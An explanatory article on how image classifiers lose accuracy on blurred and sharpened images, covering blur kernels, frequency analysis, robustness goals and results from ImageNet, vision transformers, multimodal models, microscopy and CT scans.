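# Generalising to blurred and sharpened images: out-of-distribution robustness in image classifiers

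## What blur, sharpening and distribution shift are

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "phone" or "radio". Most current classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers run labelled training images through the network, adjust the weights until the answers match the labels, and then measure accuracy on test images not used in training. Modas (2022) points out in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that this measurement rests on the assumption that the test images typically come from the same distribution as the training images.

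Ordinary photography breaks this assumption when a lens misses focus, a hand shakes, or a phone's software exaggerates the edges. People can often still name the object in these pictures, while a classifier trained on sharp photographs loses accuracy. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means keeping accuracy on test images from a distribution that training did not cover. Blur is a convenient test of it because a few lines of code can produce blur of any kind and strength. But a developer can just as easily blur the training images, and a good score on blurred test images may then mean only that training covered them.

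Researchers often give safety as the reason for wanting this kind of generalisation. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) calls it an important step towards safely deploying models in complex real-world settings. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) names medical imaging and autonomous driving as the applications where failures are most worrying. Both papers cite safety as motivation, but their experiments measure prediction error rather than accidents.

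### Same labels, different pictures

A distribution here describes how often each kind of picture turns up, together with its label. Much of the research on blur uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, observe that such collections come from photo-sharing sites, where people upload the best of several attempts. Blurred pictures are therefore rare in the training set, and equally rare in the standard test set because both come from the same pool.

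Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the test distribution. The kind relevant to blur is covariate shift, in which the images change but the classes stay the same. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the usual formal definition, in which P(X), the distribution of images X, differs between training and test, while P(Y|X), the probability of each label Y given the image, does not. If new classes also appear, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives an image of an aeroplane, the shift is called semantic shift.

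The formal version fits mild blur well and heavy blur less well. In experiments, a blurred image keeps the label of the sharp original, so a blurred photograph of a phone still counts as "phone". With enough blur, a phone and a radio look nearly the same, and no classifier could recover the label reliably. Some of the error on very blurred images therefore comes from lost information, and better generalisation cannot remove it.

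There is also no clear line between "in" and "out" of the distribution. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, argues that the boundary is necessarily arbitrary, since every image outside the training set is new to the classifier in some way, and that distance in pixel values is a poor guide to difficulty. Two views of one object can differ in almost every pixel and still be easy to classify. For blur, at least, developers can state which kinds and strengths they used in training, and a claim of OOD generalisation carries little information unless they do.

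### Answering correctly and noticing that something is odd

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means giving the right label to an image from a different distribution than the training data. Many papers with "out-of-distribution" in their titles are instead about OOD detection, which means recognising that an input comes from a different distribution, usually by computing a score for each image and flagging those beyond a threshold. Given a blurred photograph of a phone, a classifier that generalises labels it "phone", while a detector may flag the photograph as unusual without identifying the object.

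Vasiljevic and colleagues found that a network trained on sharp photographs made less confident predictions on blurred ones, and they suggest that a system could respond to low confidence by asking the user for another picture. This helps someone holding a phone, but a moving car may not be able to take a second picture. Low confidence is also an unreliable sign of out-of-distribution images in general. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier can be unsure about an ordinary image and sure about one from outside its training distribution, because its confidence reflects which known label fits best and carries no direct information about where the image came from.

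Researchers disagree on whether a detector should flag blurred images. *COOkeD* (2025) treats images with covariate shift as in-distribution, because the classifier should be able to classify them, and flags only new classes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead counts each corruption as a distinct OOD family, because different shifts call for different responses. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) allows for both views by treating new classes and changed appearance as two independent axes. It gives the example of a system running at night, where the objects are familiar but a warning is still useful because accuracy will probably drop.

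The two goals can conflict. Spratling reasons that a model built to tolerate changes in appearance is likely to classify more images of unknown objects with high certainty. Higher accuracy on blurred phones therefore does not imply better detection of objects that are neither phones nor radios, and a detection score is weak evidence of accuracy under blur.

### Blur as a weighted average

In a blurred image, each pixel holds a weighted average of the light that belonged to several neighbouring pixels in the sharp one. The weights form a small array, the blur kernel, which opticians call the point-spread function because it is the shape into which a single bright point spreads. Sliding the kernel across the picture and taking the weighted average at every position is an operation called convolution. With x for the sharp image, k for the kernel and y for the result,

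y(i, j) = Σ k(m, n) · x(i − m, j − n),

where the sum runs over all entries (m, n) of the kernel. The weights add up to one, so the picture as a whole gets neither lighter nor darker.

A row of pixels crossing an edge might have brightness 30, 30, 30, 90, 90, 90. A kernel that averages each pixel with its two neighbours changes the row to 30, 30, 50, 70, 90, 90. The edge is still there, but brightness now rises from 30 to 90 in three steps instead of one.

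What distinguishes one sort of blur from another is mostly the shape of the kernel.

| Blur | Cause | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus | The object lies away from the plane of focus | A disk of equal weights, which is an image of the lens opening |
| Linear motion | The subject or camera moves steadily during the exposure | A line one pixel wide, as long as the movement |
| Camera shake | The hand wanders during the exposure | An irregular path, brighter where the camera lingered |
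| Gaussian | Mostly a mathematical convenience | A bell-shaped bump whose width is the standard deviation σ |

Vasiljevic and colleagues simulated defocus with disks 2 to 8 pixels in radius, horizontal and vertical motion with lines 4 or 8 pixels long, and camera shake with 100 random curves through six control points. Each curve gave a 17-by-17-pixel kernel whose intensity varied along the path. A Gaussian kernel does not look much like any of these. It fades smoothly in all directions, whereas an out-of-focus lens turns a point of light into a disk with a distinct edge.

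Two experiments that use the same blur kernel size can test quite different amounts of blur if their image sizes differ. Vasiljevic and colleagues resized every image so that its shorter side was 384 pixels, blurred it, and then rescaled it for the network. A disk with a radius of 8 pixels at that size shrinks to a radius of about 5.3 pixels if the network receives the image at 256 pixels, and grows to about 10.7 at 512.

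Using one kernel for the whole picture is also a simplification. Defocus depends on depth, so a photograph often has a sharp face in front of a soft background, and a rotating camera smears the corners more than the centre. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) includes two more kinds of blur that a single kernel cannot describe. Glass blur scatters pixels locally, as if the scene were viewed through frosted glass. Zoom blur occurs when the camera moves rapidly towards the object, and it leaves streaks that lengthen away from the centre. The paper groups blur with noise, fog, compression and similar damage as common corruptions, meaning degradations not designed to fool a classifier, and applies each one at five levels of severity.

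### Sharpening

Sharpening amplifies fine detail. The standard method has the confusing name of unsharp masking, from a darkroom technique that used a deliberately blurred copy of the negative. The digital version blurs a copy of the image, subtracts the copy from the original so that only the fine detail remains, and adds a multiple of that detail back:

sharpened x = x + a · (x − blurred x).

The number a sets the amount of sharpening. With a = 1 and the same three-pixel average, the row of pixels above becomes 30, 30, 10, 110, 90, 90. The dark side of the edge now has a pixel darker than any in the original, and the light side has one lighter than any in the original. Viewers see this as crispness, or as a halo when the sharpening is strong.

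Sharpening can cause distribution shift, partly because it is common and rarely recorded. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, list it among the finishing steps in a phone camera and note that two manufacturers can tune the same processing chip to produce different-looking photographs. Some developers also deliberately sharpen images before classifying them. *Leveraging Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Skin Cancer Classification* (2024) describes a classifier whose images first go through unsharp masking with σ = 2 and a = 1.2, to bring out edges and small details. A clinic that omitted this step would give the classifier images from a different distribution, even if it used the same camera.

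In machine learning, "sharpness" also has a meaning unrelated to image focus. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. A minimum of the loss is "sharp" if the loss rises steeply when the weights change slightly.

### Spatial frequency, with a worked example

Blur and sharpening are easiest to compare through spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness varies across an image. Large shapes and gradual shading have low frequencies, while hair, print and fabric have high ones. The unit is cycles per pixel, so stripes that repeat every 20 pixels have a frequency of 0.05, and those that repeat every 4 pixels have a frequency of 0.25. The finest pattern a pixel grid can hold, alternating light and dark pixels, has a frequency of 0.5.

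Any image is a sum of such wavy patterns at different frequencies, directions and strengths, and the Fourier transform finds them. It is useful here because convolving an image with a kernel multiplies each frequency by a number, a theorem that *Real-time Blind Deblurring Based on Lightweight Deep-Wiener-Network* (2022) takes as its starting point. Blur therefore only changes the strength of the existing patterns, mostly weakening them.

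For Gaussian blur the number has a simple form. Take stripes with brightness cos(2πfx), where f is the frequency. Blurring replaces each point by the average of cos(2πf(x − s)) over shifts s, with bell-shaped weights. Because the weights are symmetric, the sine terms cancel, and what remains is the original pattern cos(2πfx) times the average of cos(2πfs). That average equals

H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²).

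The same formula holds for stripes in any direction. *Machine Learning Pipeline for Denoising Low Signal-To-Noise Ratio and Out-of-Distribution Transmission Electron* (2025) writes it with f² = u² + v², where u and v are the horizontal and vertical frequencies.

When σ is 2 pixels, the exponent at f = 0.05 is −0.197 and H is 0.82, so the broad stripes keep 82% of their contrast. At f = 0.25 the exponent is −4.93 and H is 0.007, so the fine stripes keep 0.7%. A fivefold rise in frequency multiplies the exponent by 25, which is why Gaussian blur preserves large shapes but removes nearly all fine texture.

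Unsharp masking with the same kernel multiplies each frequency by 1 + a · (1 − H(f)). This multiplier rises from about 1 at frequencies the blur would barely change towards 1 + a at frequencies it would remove.

| Pattern | Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | Sharpening, a = 1 | Blur, then sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad stripes, 0.05 cycles per pixel | 0.82 | 1.18 | 0.97 |
| Fine stripes, 0.25 cycles per pixel | 0.007 | 1.99 | 0.014 |

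In the last column, sharpening almost restores the broad stripes but barely changes the fine ones, because their contrast is still close to zero after being doubled. Saving the blurred image can then erase the fine stripes entirely. Suppose they originally swing 50 grey levels either side of a mid-grey of 128, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. After the blur they swing by 0.36 of a level, so rounding to whole numbers turns every pixel into 128, and no later sharpening can recover them. Sharpening the original image is limited by the range of the scale. Stripes that already swing by 70 levels would need to swing by about 140, which runs past both black and white, so the software cuts the values off at 0 and 255.

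Other kernels affect the same stripes differently. A horizontal motion blur 8 pixels long multiplies upright stripes by 0.76 at 0.05 cycles per pixel and by exactly zero at 0.25. At about 0.19, the multiplier is roughly −0.22, so light stripes appear where dark ones should be. The blur leaves stripes parallel to the motion unchanged. A Gaussian kernel never reverses a pattern and blurs equally in all directions. All these kernels are low-pass filters, meaning that they weaken high frequencies overall, but training a network to cope with one does not expose it to the particular damage done by another.

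Yin and colleagues show that natural images are concentrated at low frequencies and that many kinds of blur mainly remove or change the high-frequency content. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines covariate shift in terms of frequency, as a change in the fine detail that accompanies a given coarse image while the distribution of coarse images stays the same. Blur and sharpening nearly fit this definition, but a blur with σ = 2 already reduces the contrast of the broad stripes by 18%, and whether that counts as a change to the coarse image depends on where one draws the line between coarse and fine.

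### Three versions of the goal

"Robust to blur" can mean several things, and a classifier may be robust in one sense but not another. Let h be the classifier, k a particular change to the image (say, blurring with a disk of radius 4), and K a family of such changes. R(h, k) is the error rate of h on test images after change k.

One goal is *low average error*, which means choosing h to make the average of R(h, k) small when k is drawn from K according to some set of probabilities. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness this way, with probabilities meant to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world. The best h depends on those probabilities, which can differ between applications because, for example, security camera images and phone photos contain different mixtures of blurs.

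The goal of *low worst-case error* is to choose h so that the largest R(h, k) in the family is small. It doesn't depend on how probable each k is, so a rare blur counts as much as a common one.

*Low error on unseen changes* means that a classifier trained with some members of K, or none, has low error on the rest. Eastwood and colleagues describe the general problem, domain generalisation, in which a method learns from several training distributions and is then applied to related ones absent from training.

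A classifier can have a lower average error than another but a higher worst-case error. Suppose the family contains ten equally likely blurs. Classifier A makes 20% errors on nine of them and 80% on the tenth, while classifier B makes 30% errors on all ten. A has the lower average error, 26% against 30%, but its worst-case error is 80% against B's 30%. Eastwood and colleagues propose a compromise that requires low error with a chosen probability α over the possible shifts. With α at 0.9, A is better, because its error is at most 20% on nine of the ten blurs. With α at 1, the requirement becomes the worst case. They argue that average-case training leaves a system vulnerable to some shifts, and that worst-case training makes it too cautious because the worst outcome seldom occurs. The strength of this argument depends on the consequences of errors on the tenth blur.

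The goal for unseen changes is the hardest to define. Eastwood and colleagues note that performing well on every possible distribution, given data from only a few, is impossible without some restriction on how the distributions may differ. Anyone who claims that a network generalises to new blur assumes such a restriction, often without saying so, for example that new kernels will also be low-pass. Unseen changes also differ in how new they are. For a network trained on disk blur of radius 4, a disk of radius 8 is new, a motion kernel is newer, and glass blur is newer still. Modas gives a similar example for rotation, where augmenting training images with random rotations of up to 10 degrees may not be enough for a network to handle larger angles.

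A separate line of research, which developed around deliberate attacks, studies the worst case. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too slight for a person to see, that someone computes to make a particular classifier give the wrong answer. In the common formal definition, which Modas sets out, the perturbation is the added pattern δ that most increases the classifier's loss while staying within a chosen radius ε.

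Blur differs from adversarial perturbations because it comes from optics, does not depend on the classifier, and can be large. The blur in the worked example changes the brightest pixels of the fine stripes by about 50 grey levels, far more than adversarial budgets usually allow. An attacker could still choose the blur, and it then matters whether they must use one kernel for all images or can pick a new one for each. Suppose there are two images and two kernels, and each kernel causes an error on a different image. Either kernel gives an error rate of 50%, so that is the worst case over the family, but an attacker who picks a kernel for each image can reach 100%.

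## How far accuracy falls on blurred and sharpened images

Researchers usually report the effect of blur as a change in top-1 or top-5 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of images for which the network's highest-ranked class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy accepts the label anywhere among the five highest-ranked classes, because many photographs show more than one object. ImageNet's standard test has 1,000 classes, so random guessing would score 0.1% for top-1 and 0.5% for top-5.

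### The first measurements

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class. The networks ranged from an eight-layer version of AlexNet to the much deeper GoogLeNet. Dodge and Karam applied one distortion at a time to the photographs: Gaussian blur (σ from 1 to 9 pixels), random noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression.

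All four networks lost a good deal of accuracy even under moderate blur. One recognised a Persian cat in the original photograph but labelled it a toy poodle when the photograph was blurred at σ = 2. The two deeper networks lost accuracy more slowly under noise, so depth seemed to help there, but Dodge and Karam describe all four as very sensitive to blur. JPEG compression did little harm until the quality setting dropped below 10 out of 100, and the networks also tolerated low contrast.

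The ranking of blur and noise as the worst distortions depends partly on the strengths chosen. There is no common unit for comparing the severity of a blur of σ = 5 with that of a JPEG quality of 10, and the networks would have seemed more robust if the range of blurs had been narrower. The steep fall in accuracy at moderate blur is a more reliable result than the ranking.

Vasiljevic and colleagues measured the fall in accuracy for VGG-16, one of the same four networks. The table gives its top-5 accuracy in per cent. The columns show the length in pixels of the pictures' shorter side after they were rescaled for the network. The kernel sizes are for pictures 384 pixels on the shorter side.

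| Test images | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 76.1 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| Defocus, radius 2 | 74.8 | 88.1 | 85.4 |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 68.5 | 81.5 | 66.9 |
| Defocus, radius 6 | 61.0 | 72.7 | 40.6 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 53.3 | 61.0 | 22.5 |
| Horizontal motion, length 8 | 70.7 | 83.3 | 71.5 |
| Camera shake | 58.9 | 69.0 | 44.8 |
| Gaussian, σ = 4 | 56.3 | 62.4 | 19.8 |
| Gaussian, σ = 8 | 30.2 | 17.4 | 3.4 |

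At 256 pixels, VGG-16's accuracy fell by less than 3 points over the first two pixels of defocus radius, then by 6.6, 8.8 and 11.7 points over each further two. ResNet, a newer design, started slightly higher and declined similarly, from 92.9% on sharp images to 66.1% at radius 8, so the problem was not limited to VGG-16.

Blur lowers performance more when a task requires exact positions. Vasiljevic and colleagues also tested a network that assigns a class to every pixel, and scored it by how much its regions overlapped the correct ones. The score fell from 70.0% on sharp images to 50.0% at radius 4 and 23.1% at radius 8, a third of its original value. VGG-16 kept two thirds of its classification accuracy under the same blur.

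### Enlarging a blurred picture makes it harder

VGG-16 is equally accurate on sharp photographs at 256 and 512 pixels. With a defocus radius of 8, going from 256 to 512 pixels lowers its accuracy from 61.0% to 22.5%, even though the camera and scene are the same.

Enlarging the image stretches the blur too, while the network's filters stay the same size in pixels. Every pattern that survived the blur now varies half as fast from one pixel to the next, so filters that respond to fine detail have even less to detect. Object size alone can't explain the drop, because VGG-16's developers trained it at both scales.

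Shrinking the picture reduces blur but also lowers accuracy on sharp images. At 128 pixels, that accuracy is only 76.1%, probably because, as Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest, objects are then smaller than any in the training images. The smallest size is best only for the heaviest blur in the table, the Gaussian with σ = 8.

Settings chosen on sharp images can reduce accuracy on blurred ones. VGG-16's developers recommended averaging its predictions at 256 and 512 pixels. This gives the best accuracy on sharp images, 92.2%, which is 1.3 points higher than using 256 pixels alone. At a blur radius of 8, averaging gives 51.4%, almost 10 points lower than using 256 alone.

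The shape of the kernel also affects the result, although this isn't obvious from the table. A disk of radius r has a standard deviation of r/2 along each axis, so a disk of radius 8 spreads light as widely as a Gaussian with σ = 4. VGG-16's accuracies under these two blurs are close at every size (61.0% and 62.4% at 256 pixels, for example), but this doesn't show that only the width of a blur matters.

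Real lenses blur points of light into less regular shapes than a disk. In *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) simulated four lens errors, namely coma (which turns a point of light into a comet-like shape), astigmatism, spherical aberration and trefoil. Across a variety of networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy under these blur kernels differed strongly from accuracy under disk-shaped ones. Accuracy measured with disk-shaped blur is therefore a rough guide at best to a classifier's accuracy on images from a cheap or badly aligned lens.

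### Does lower confidence make the errors safer?

A wrong answer does less harm if the system can tell that it is unsure. To measure this, Vasiljevic and colleagues calculated the entropy of VGG-16's predictions,

entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability the network gives to class c and the sum runs over all classes. Entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. At 256 pixels the average rose from 1.18 on sharp images to 2.61 at defocus radius 4 and 3.80 at radius 8. With natural logarithms, which are standard in this field, those values match an even split among about 3, 14 and 45 classes.

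The network clearly became less confident, and the same experiment allows a rough check of whether its confidence fell by the right amount. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% probability are correct. For such a classifier, the correct answer is class c with probability p(c), so the average of −log p(correct class), called the cross-entropy, must equal the average entropy of its predictions.

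| Test images | Entropy | Cross-entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1.18 | 1.21 | 0.02 |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 2.61 | 2.65 | 0.04 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 3.80 | 3.87 | 0.06 |

Cross-entropy exceeds entropy, which suggests that VGG-16 is mildly overconfident. The gap grows with blur but stays small compared with the rise in entropy, so on average the network's uncertainty rises roughly in line with its errors. However, this average can hide overconfidence on some images that is offset by underconfidence on others, and results from one network under one kind of blur are weak evidence about other models.

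Dodge and Karam's evidence on confidence is weaker still. For several example images, they plotted the probability each network assigned to the correct class, which fell as image quality fell. But that probability can be low either because the network spread probability across many classes or because it assigned nearly all of it to one wrong class, and the plots don't show which.

Even when a classifier's uncertainty is well calibrated, rejecting every uncertain prediction would discard many useful answers along with the errors. At radius 8, the correct label is still among VGG-16's top five for 61% of images.

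### People on the same task

Comparing networks with people would show how much of the error comes from lost information. If people also failed on a heavily blurred photograph, there would be less reason to attribute the error to the network.

Dodge and Karam describe a related experiment by Ullman and colleagues, who repeatedly cropped photographs and asked people whether they could still recognise the object. The smallest crops that people could recognise were blurry because they covered very small regions of the original, and deep networks recognised them less well than people did. But a tiny crop removes an object's surroundings as well as its fine detail, whereas a badly focused photograph keeps the surroundings, so the experiment doesn't measure how large the human advantage is on an ordinary blurred photograph.

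After further training on a mixture of sharp and defocused images, VGG-16's top-5 accuracy at blur radius 8 rose from 61% to 87%. Most of the information needed for a top-5 answer must therefore still be in those images, regardless of how well people recognise them.

### Vision transformers and multimodal models

The networks of 2016 mostly applied small filters to neighbouring pixels. Many newer ones are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compute how every patch relates to the others. It isn't obvious in advance whether this design helps with blur.

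*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) compares DeiT, a common vision transformer, with versions that focus on a limited number of regions in each image. The models were trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on the blurs from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. At severity 3 out of 5, accuracy across ten models ranged as follows.

| Blur at severity 3 | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
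|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 10.4% | 26.6% |
| Glass | 20.6% | 32.2% |
| Motion | 19.1% | 34.8% |
| Zoom | 23.2% | 34.8% |

Defocus was the hardest blur for all ten models. The models are small and were trained on few classes, so their low scores don't represent the state of the art. How the blurs rank in difficulty also depends on how the benchmark defines its severity levels, because severity 3 may not be equally severe for defocus and zoom.

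Larger models often build on CLIP, a family of image encoders that learn to match pictures with captions. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Tu and colleagues tested 84 CLIP models under ten types of corruption and found that the encoder's architecture strongly affected sensitivity to blur. A single accuracy figure for CLIP on blurred images would therefore hide large differences between architectures.

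Multimodal language models connect an image encoder to a language model and answer questions about pictures. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested three open models of this kind in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*. Blur affected the models' accuracy very differently on two of the tests. TextVQA requires the model to read writing in a photograph, while ScienceQA consists of multiple-choice science questions. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and for ScienceQA they cover the questions that come with an image.

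| Model and test | Original | Motion blur | Defocus |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, TextVQA | 58.2 | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, TextVQA | 63.8 | 55.1 | 51.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, TextVQA | 77.9 | 61.4 | 54.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, ScienceQA | 64.9 | 65.1 | 65.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, ScienceQA | 71.3 | 71.5 | 72.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, ScienceQA | 79.3 | 75.8 | 75.7 |

Qwen leads the older LLaVA model by almost 20 points at reading text in the original photographs, but this lead disappears under defocus. Qwen's advantage apparently depended on fine detail that the blur removed. Ranking the models on the original photographs alone would not reveal this loss.

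On ScienceQA, both LLaVA models score slightly higher on blurred images, which Xing and colleagues call a visual-quality paradox. They propose that blur may suppress distracting detail, and they show that one LLaVA model's attention becomes more concentrated as images degrade. That is possible, but the gains on this test are less than one point, and more concentrated attention doesn't prove that the model uses the picture better. A simpler explanation is that many of the models' answers didn't depend much on the picture in the first place.

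*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) increases Gaussian blur step by step and records at each step whether the model has kept its original answer up to that point. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answers correctly at all levels of blur. A model whose answer never changes could have excellent vision, or it could be guessing from the wording of the question. Accuracy under blur can't distinguish between the two, so a flat accuracy curve is weaker evidence of robustness for a multimodal model than for a plain classifier.

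These studies don't show how much of the 2016 loss in accuracy remains in the best current systems, because they test small or mid-sized models, mostly on other tasks. A fair comparison would test large current models on the same blurred ImageNet photographs at the same scale. Even then, a model might score well only because its web training images included blurred ones.

### Out-of-focus microscope images

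Microscope images can be blurred because a slide has some thickness and the lens can focus on only one depth at a time. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) measures how well various networks classify individual cells in small, low-resolution patches of tissue images. Accuracy stays nearly level up to a blur of σ = 0.4 and falls quickly from σ = 0.8. Blurring the patches before they are resized, as would happen in a microscope, gives similar results to blurring them afterwards, once the blur strengths are put on the same scale.

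The paper describes this response as threshold-like. Part of the threshold may come from the blur itself. If software samples the Gaussian kernel at whole pixels, as it usually does, the central pixel keeps about 92% of the weight along each axis at σ = 0.4, which barely changes the picture, but only half at σ = 0.8. Doubling σ in this range is therefore a much bigger change than it looks, particularly for a cell only a few dozen pixels wide.

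In this experiment, vision transformers had the highest accuracy on both clean and blurred patches, but their accuracy also fell most steeply with blur. They are still the best choice for accuracy, though their advantage is smaller on blurred slides than on sharp ones. Large pretrained models showed no more resistance to blur than compact convolutional networks.

Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, found a more complete failure. They trained networks to separate cancerous from benign prostate tissue and blurred the test images by averaging squares of up to 20 by 20 pixels. Networks trained without their main set of random image changes fell to roughly 50% accuracy, which is chance level if the two classes are balanced. Both experiments blurred images in software, so they don't measure how often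 or how badly a hospital's own scanner loses focus.

### Sharpened images

Pohjonen and colleagues ran the same test in the other direction and sharpened the images in steps. Their strongest setting replaces each pixel by nine times its own value minus the sum of its eight neighbours. Written in terms of the average over the 3-by-3 square, this is

sharpened x = x + 9 · (x − average x),

which is unsharp masking with a = 9. They blended this version with the original in steps of a tenth, so the amount of sharpening ran from a = 0.9 to a = 9. For comparison, the skin-cancer classifier mentioned earlier uses a = 1.2, though with a wider blur.

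Accuracy again fell to roughly 50% for networks trained without the random changes. It was almost 40 points higher at the strongest setting when the random changes included sharpening. Sharpening can therefore hurt a classifier as badly as blurring, even though it tends to make a picture look clearer to a person.

The top of that range is far beyond what an ordinary camera would apply. Pohjonen and colleagues show that images from different scanners and hospitals vary in sharpness, and they argue that differences too small to see can significantly harm a network's performance. Their controlled test only partly supports this claim, because it used artificial sharpening that increased in steps and soon became strong. On real images from another hospital, differences in tissue staining also contributed to the errors.

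#### Differences between cameras

Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, tested more ordinary differences, those that come from how a camera processes an image. They processed raw sensor readings of blood smears in twelve ways, combining three methods of reconstructing colour, two of sharpening and two of removing noise. They then trained a white-blood-cell classifier on each of the twelve sets of images and tested each one on all twelve.

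Average accuracy fell only from 0.82 to 0.80 when the processing changed between training and testing. However, one of the twelve versions caused much larger drops in a few combinations. Under a selection of the common corruptions at severity 3, accuracy fell to 0.55.

Oala and colleagues also searched for the processing settings that did the most harm while changing the images as little as possible. Changes to the black level and to noise removal were the most harmful. At the size of change they compared, adjusting the sharpening filter altered the images measurably but didn't lower accuracy. Normal variation in sharpening was therefore a minor problem for this classifier, which had also been trained on images with common random changes. The results probably differ from those for the prostate networks because both the strength of the sharpening and the training were different.

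Sharpening can mislead a classifier when it correlates with a particular class. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. They applied one of three levels of sharpening to ImageNet images and trained a simple classifier to recover the level from the embedding alone. For encoders trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, the best accuracy exceeded 80%, compared with 33% for guessing.

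Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by comparing it with the training pictures whose embeddings were most similar. When all the training images had one level of sharpening and the test image had another, accuracy was typically only slightly below normal. It fell seriously when sharpening was linked to class. For example, if the test picture is a sharpened cat, and the training set contains unsharpened cats and sharpened pictures of every other animal, the most similar training pictures may be sharpened dogs. Of the four kinds of processing they tested, only JPEG compression interfered more than sharpening in these arrangements.

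This case was deliberately extreme, but milder versions can arise by accident. If one hospital sends most of the cancer cases and its scanner sharpens images more than the others, a network can learn to associate sharpness with cancer. An average over mismatched cameras, like the one from the blood-smear experiment, would not reveal this.

Ramos and colleagues also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a recent smartphone and an older digital camera. They tested whether each encoder, given one photograph as a query, could find the matching photograph from the other type of camera. One encoder was almost perfect when the wrong answers came from the other type of camera, but scored below 85% when they came from the same type as the query. Phones and older cameras differ in more than sharpening, so sharpening can explain only part of this drop.

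#### Soft and sharp CT scans

Computed tomography (CT) offers a cleaner comparison because one scan can yield both a smooth and a sharp image. The scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles, and software combines them into an image using a filter, called a reconstruction kernel, that determines how much fine detail comes through. *Automatic calcium scoring in low-dose chest CT using deep neural networks* (2017) notes that sharper kernels make both edges and noise more prominent, and that lung-screening collections contain both smooth and sharp images. Both often exist for the same patient. *Adaptation to CT Reconstruction Kernels by Enforcing Cross-domain Feature Maps Consistency* (2022) extracts 120 pairs of smooth and sharp images from 536 studies by Moscow clinics.

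*Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) uses such pairs to test software that finds and measures lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Doctors decide on follow-up partly by nodule size, with important thresholds at 6 and 8 millimetres. Across 155 nodules, switching from a soft to a sharp kernel on the same scan changed the measured diameter by 0.27 millimetres on average. The switch moved eight nodules, or 5.2%, into a different size category.

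Nodules near the thresholds were naturally the most likely to change category. In a larger group of 367 nodules, 12% of those between 6 and 10 millimetres changed category (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%), and none of those above 10 millimetres did. The software's confidence that it had found a nodule showed no statistically detectable change between kernels. A hospital monitoring for falling confidence would therefore have had no warning that some measurements, and the follow-up advice based on them, had changed.

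## Why networks trained on sharp images fail on blurred ones

Blur could lower a classifier's accuracy for three reasons:

- *Lost information.* The picture no longer contains what anyone would need to name the object.
- *Unsuitable architecture.* The information is still there, but the network's arrangement of layers and filters cannot use it, whatever the training.
- *Learned reliance.* The network could have used what remains, but training on sharp photographs led it to depend on fine detail that blur removes.

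Retraining the same architecture on blurred images is one way to separate these explanations. Any accuracy this recovers was not lost to missing information or an unsuitable architecture. As described earlier, VGG-16 recovered most of the accuracy it had lost at a defocus radius of 8, so learned reliance is the most likely explanation at that strength. Testing this directly means changing what a network relies on while keeping the architecture and the blurred test images fixed, then measuring whether accuracy changes.

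### Useful signal at both ends of the spectrum

Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. Their low-pass filter takes an image's Fourier transform, lays the frequencies out on a square grid with the lowest in the middle, sets everything outside a central square to zero, and transforms the result back into an image. Their high-pass filter does the same, but with the highest frequencies in the middle.

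After severe low-pass filtering, the photographs look like simple globs of colour, but networks classified more than 30% of them correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Networks classified about 50% of the photographs correctly after severe high-pass filtering, which left them so faint that Yin and colleagues had to rescale the brightness to make them visible in print.

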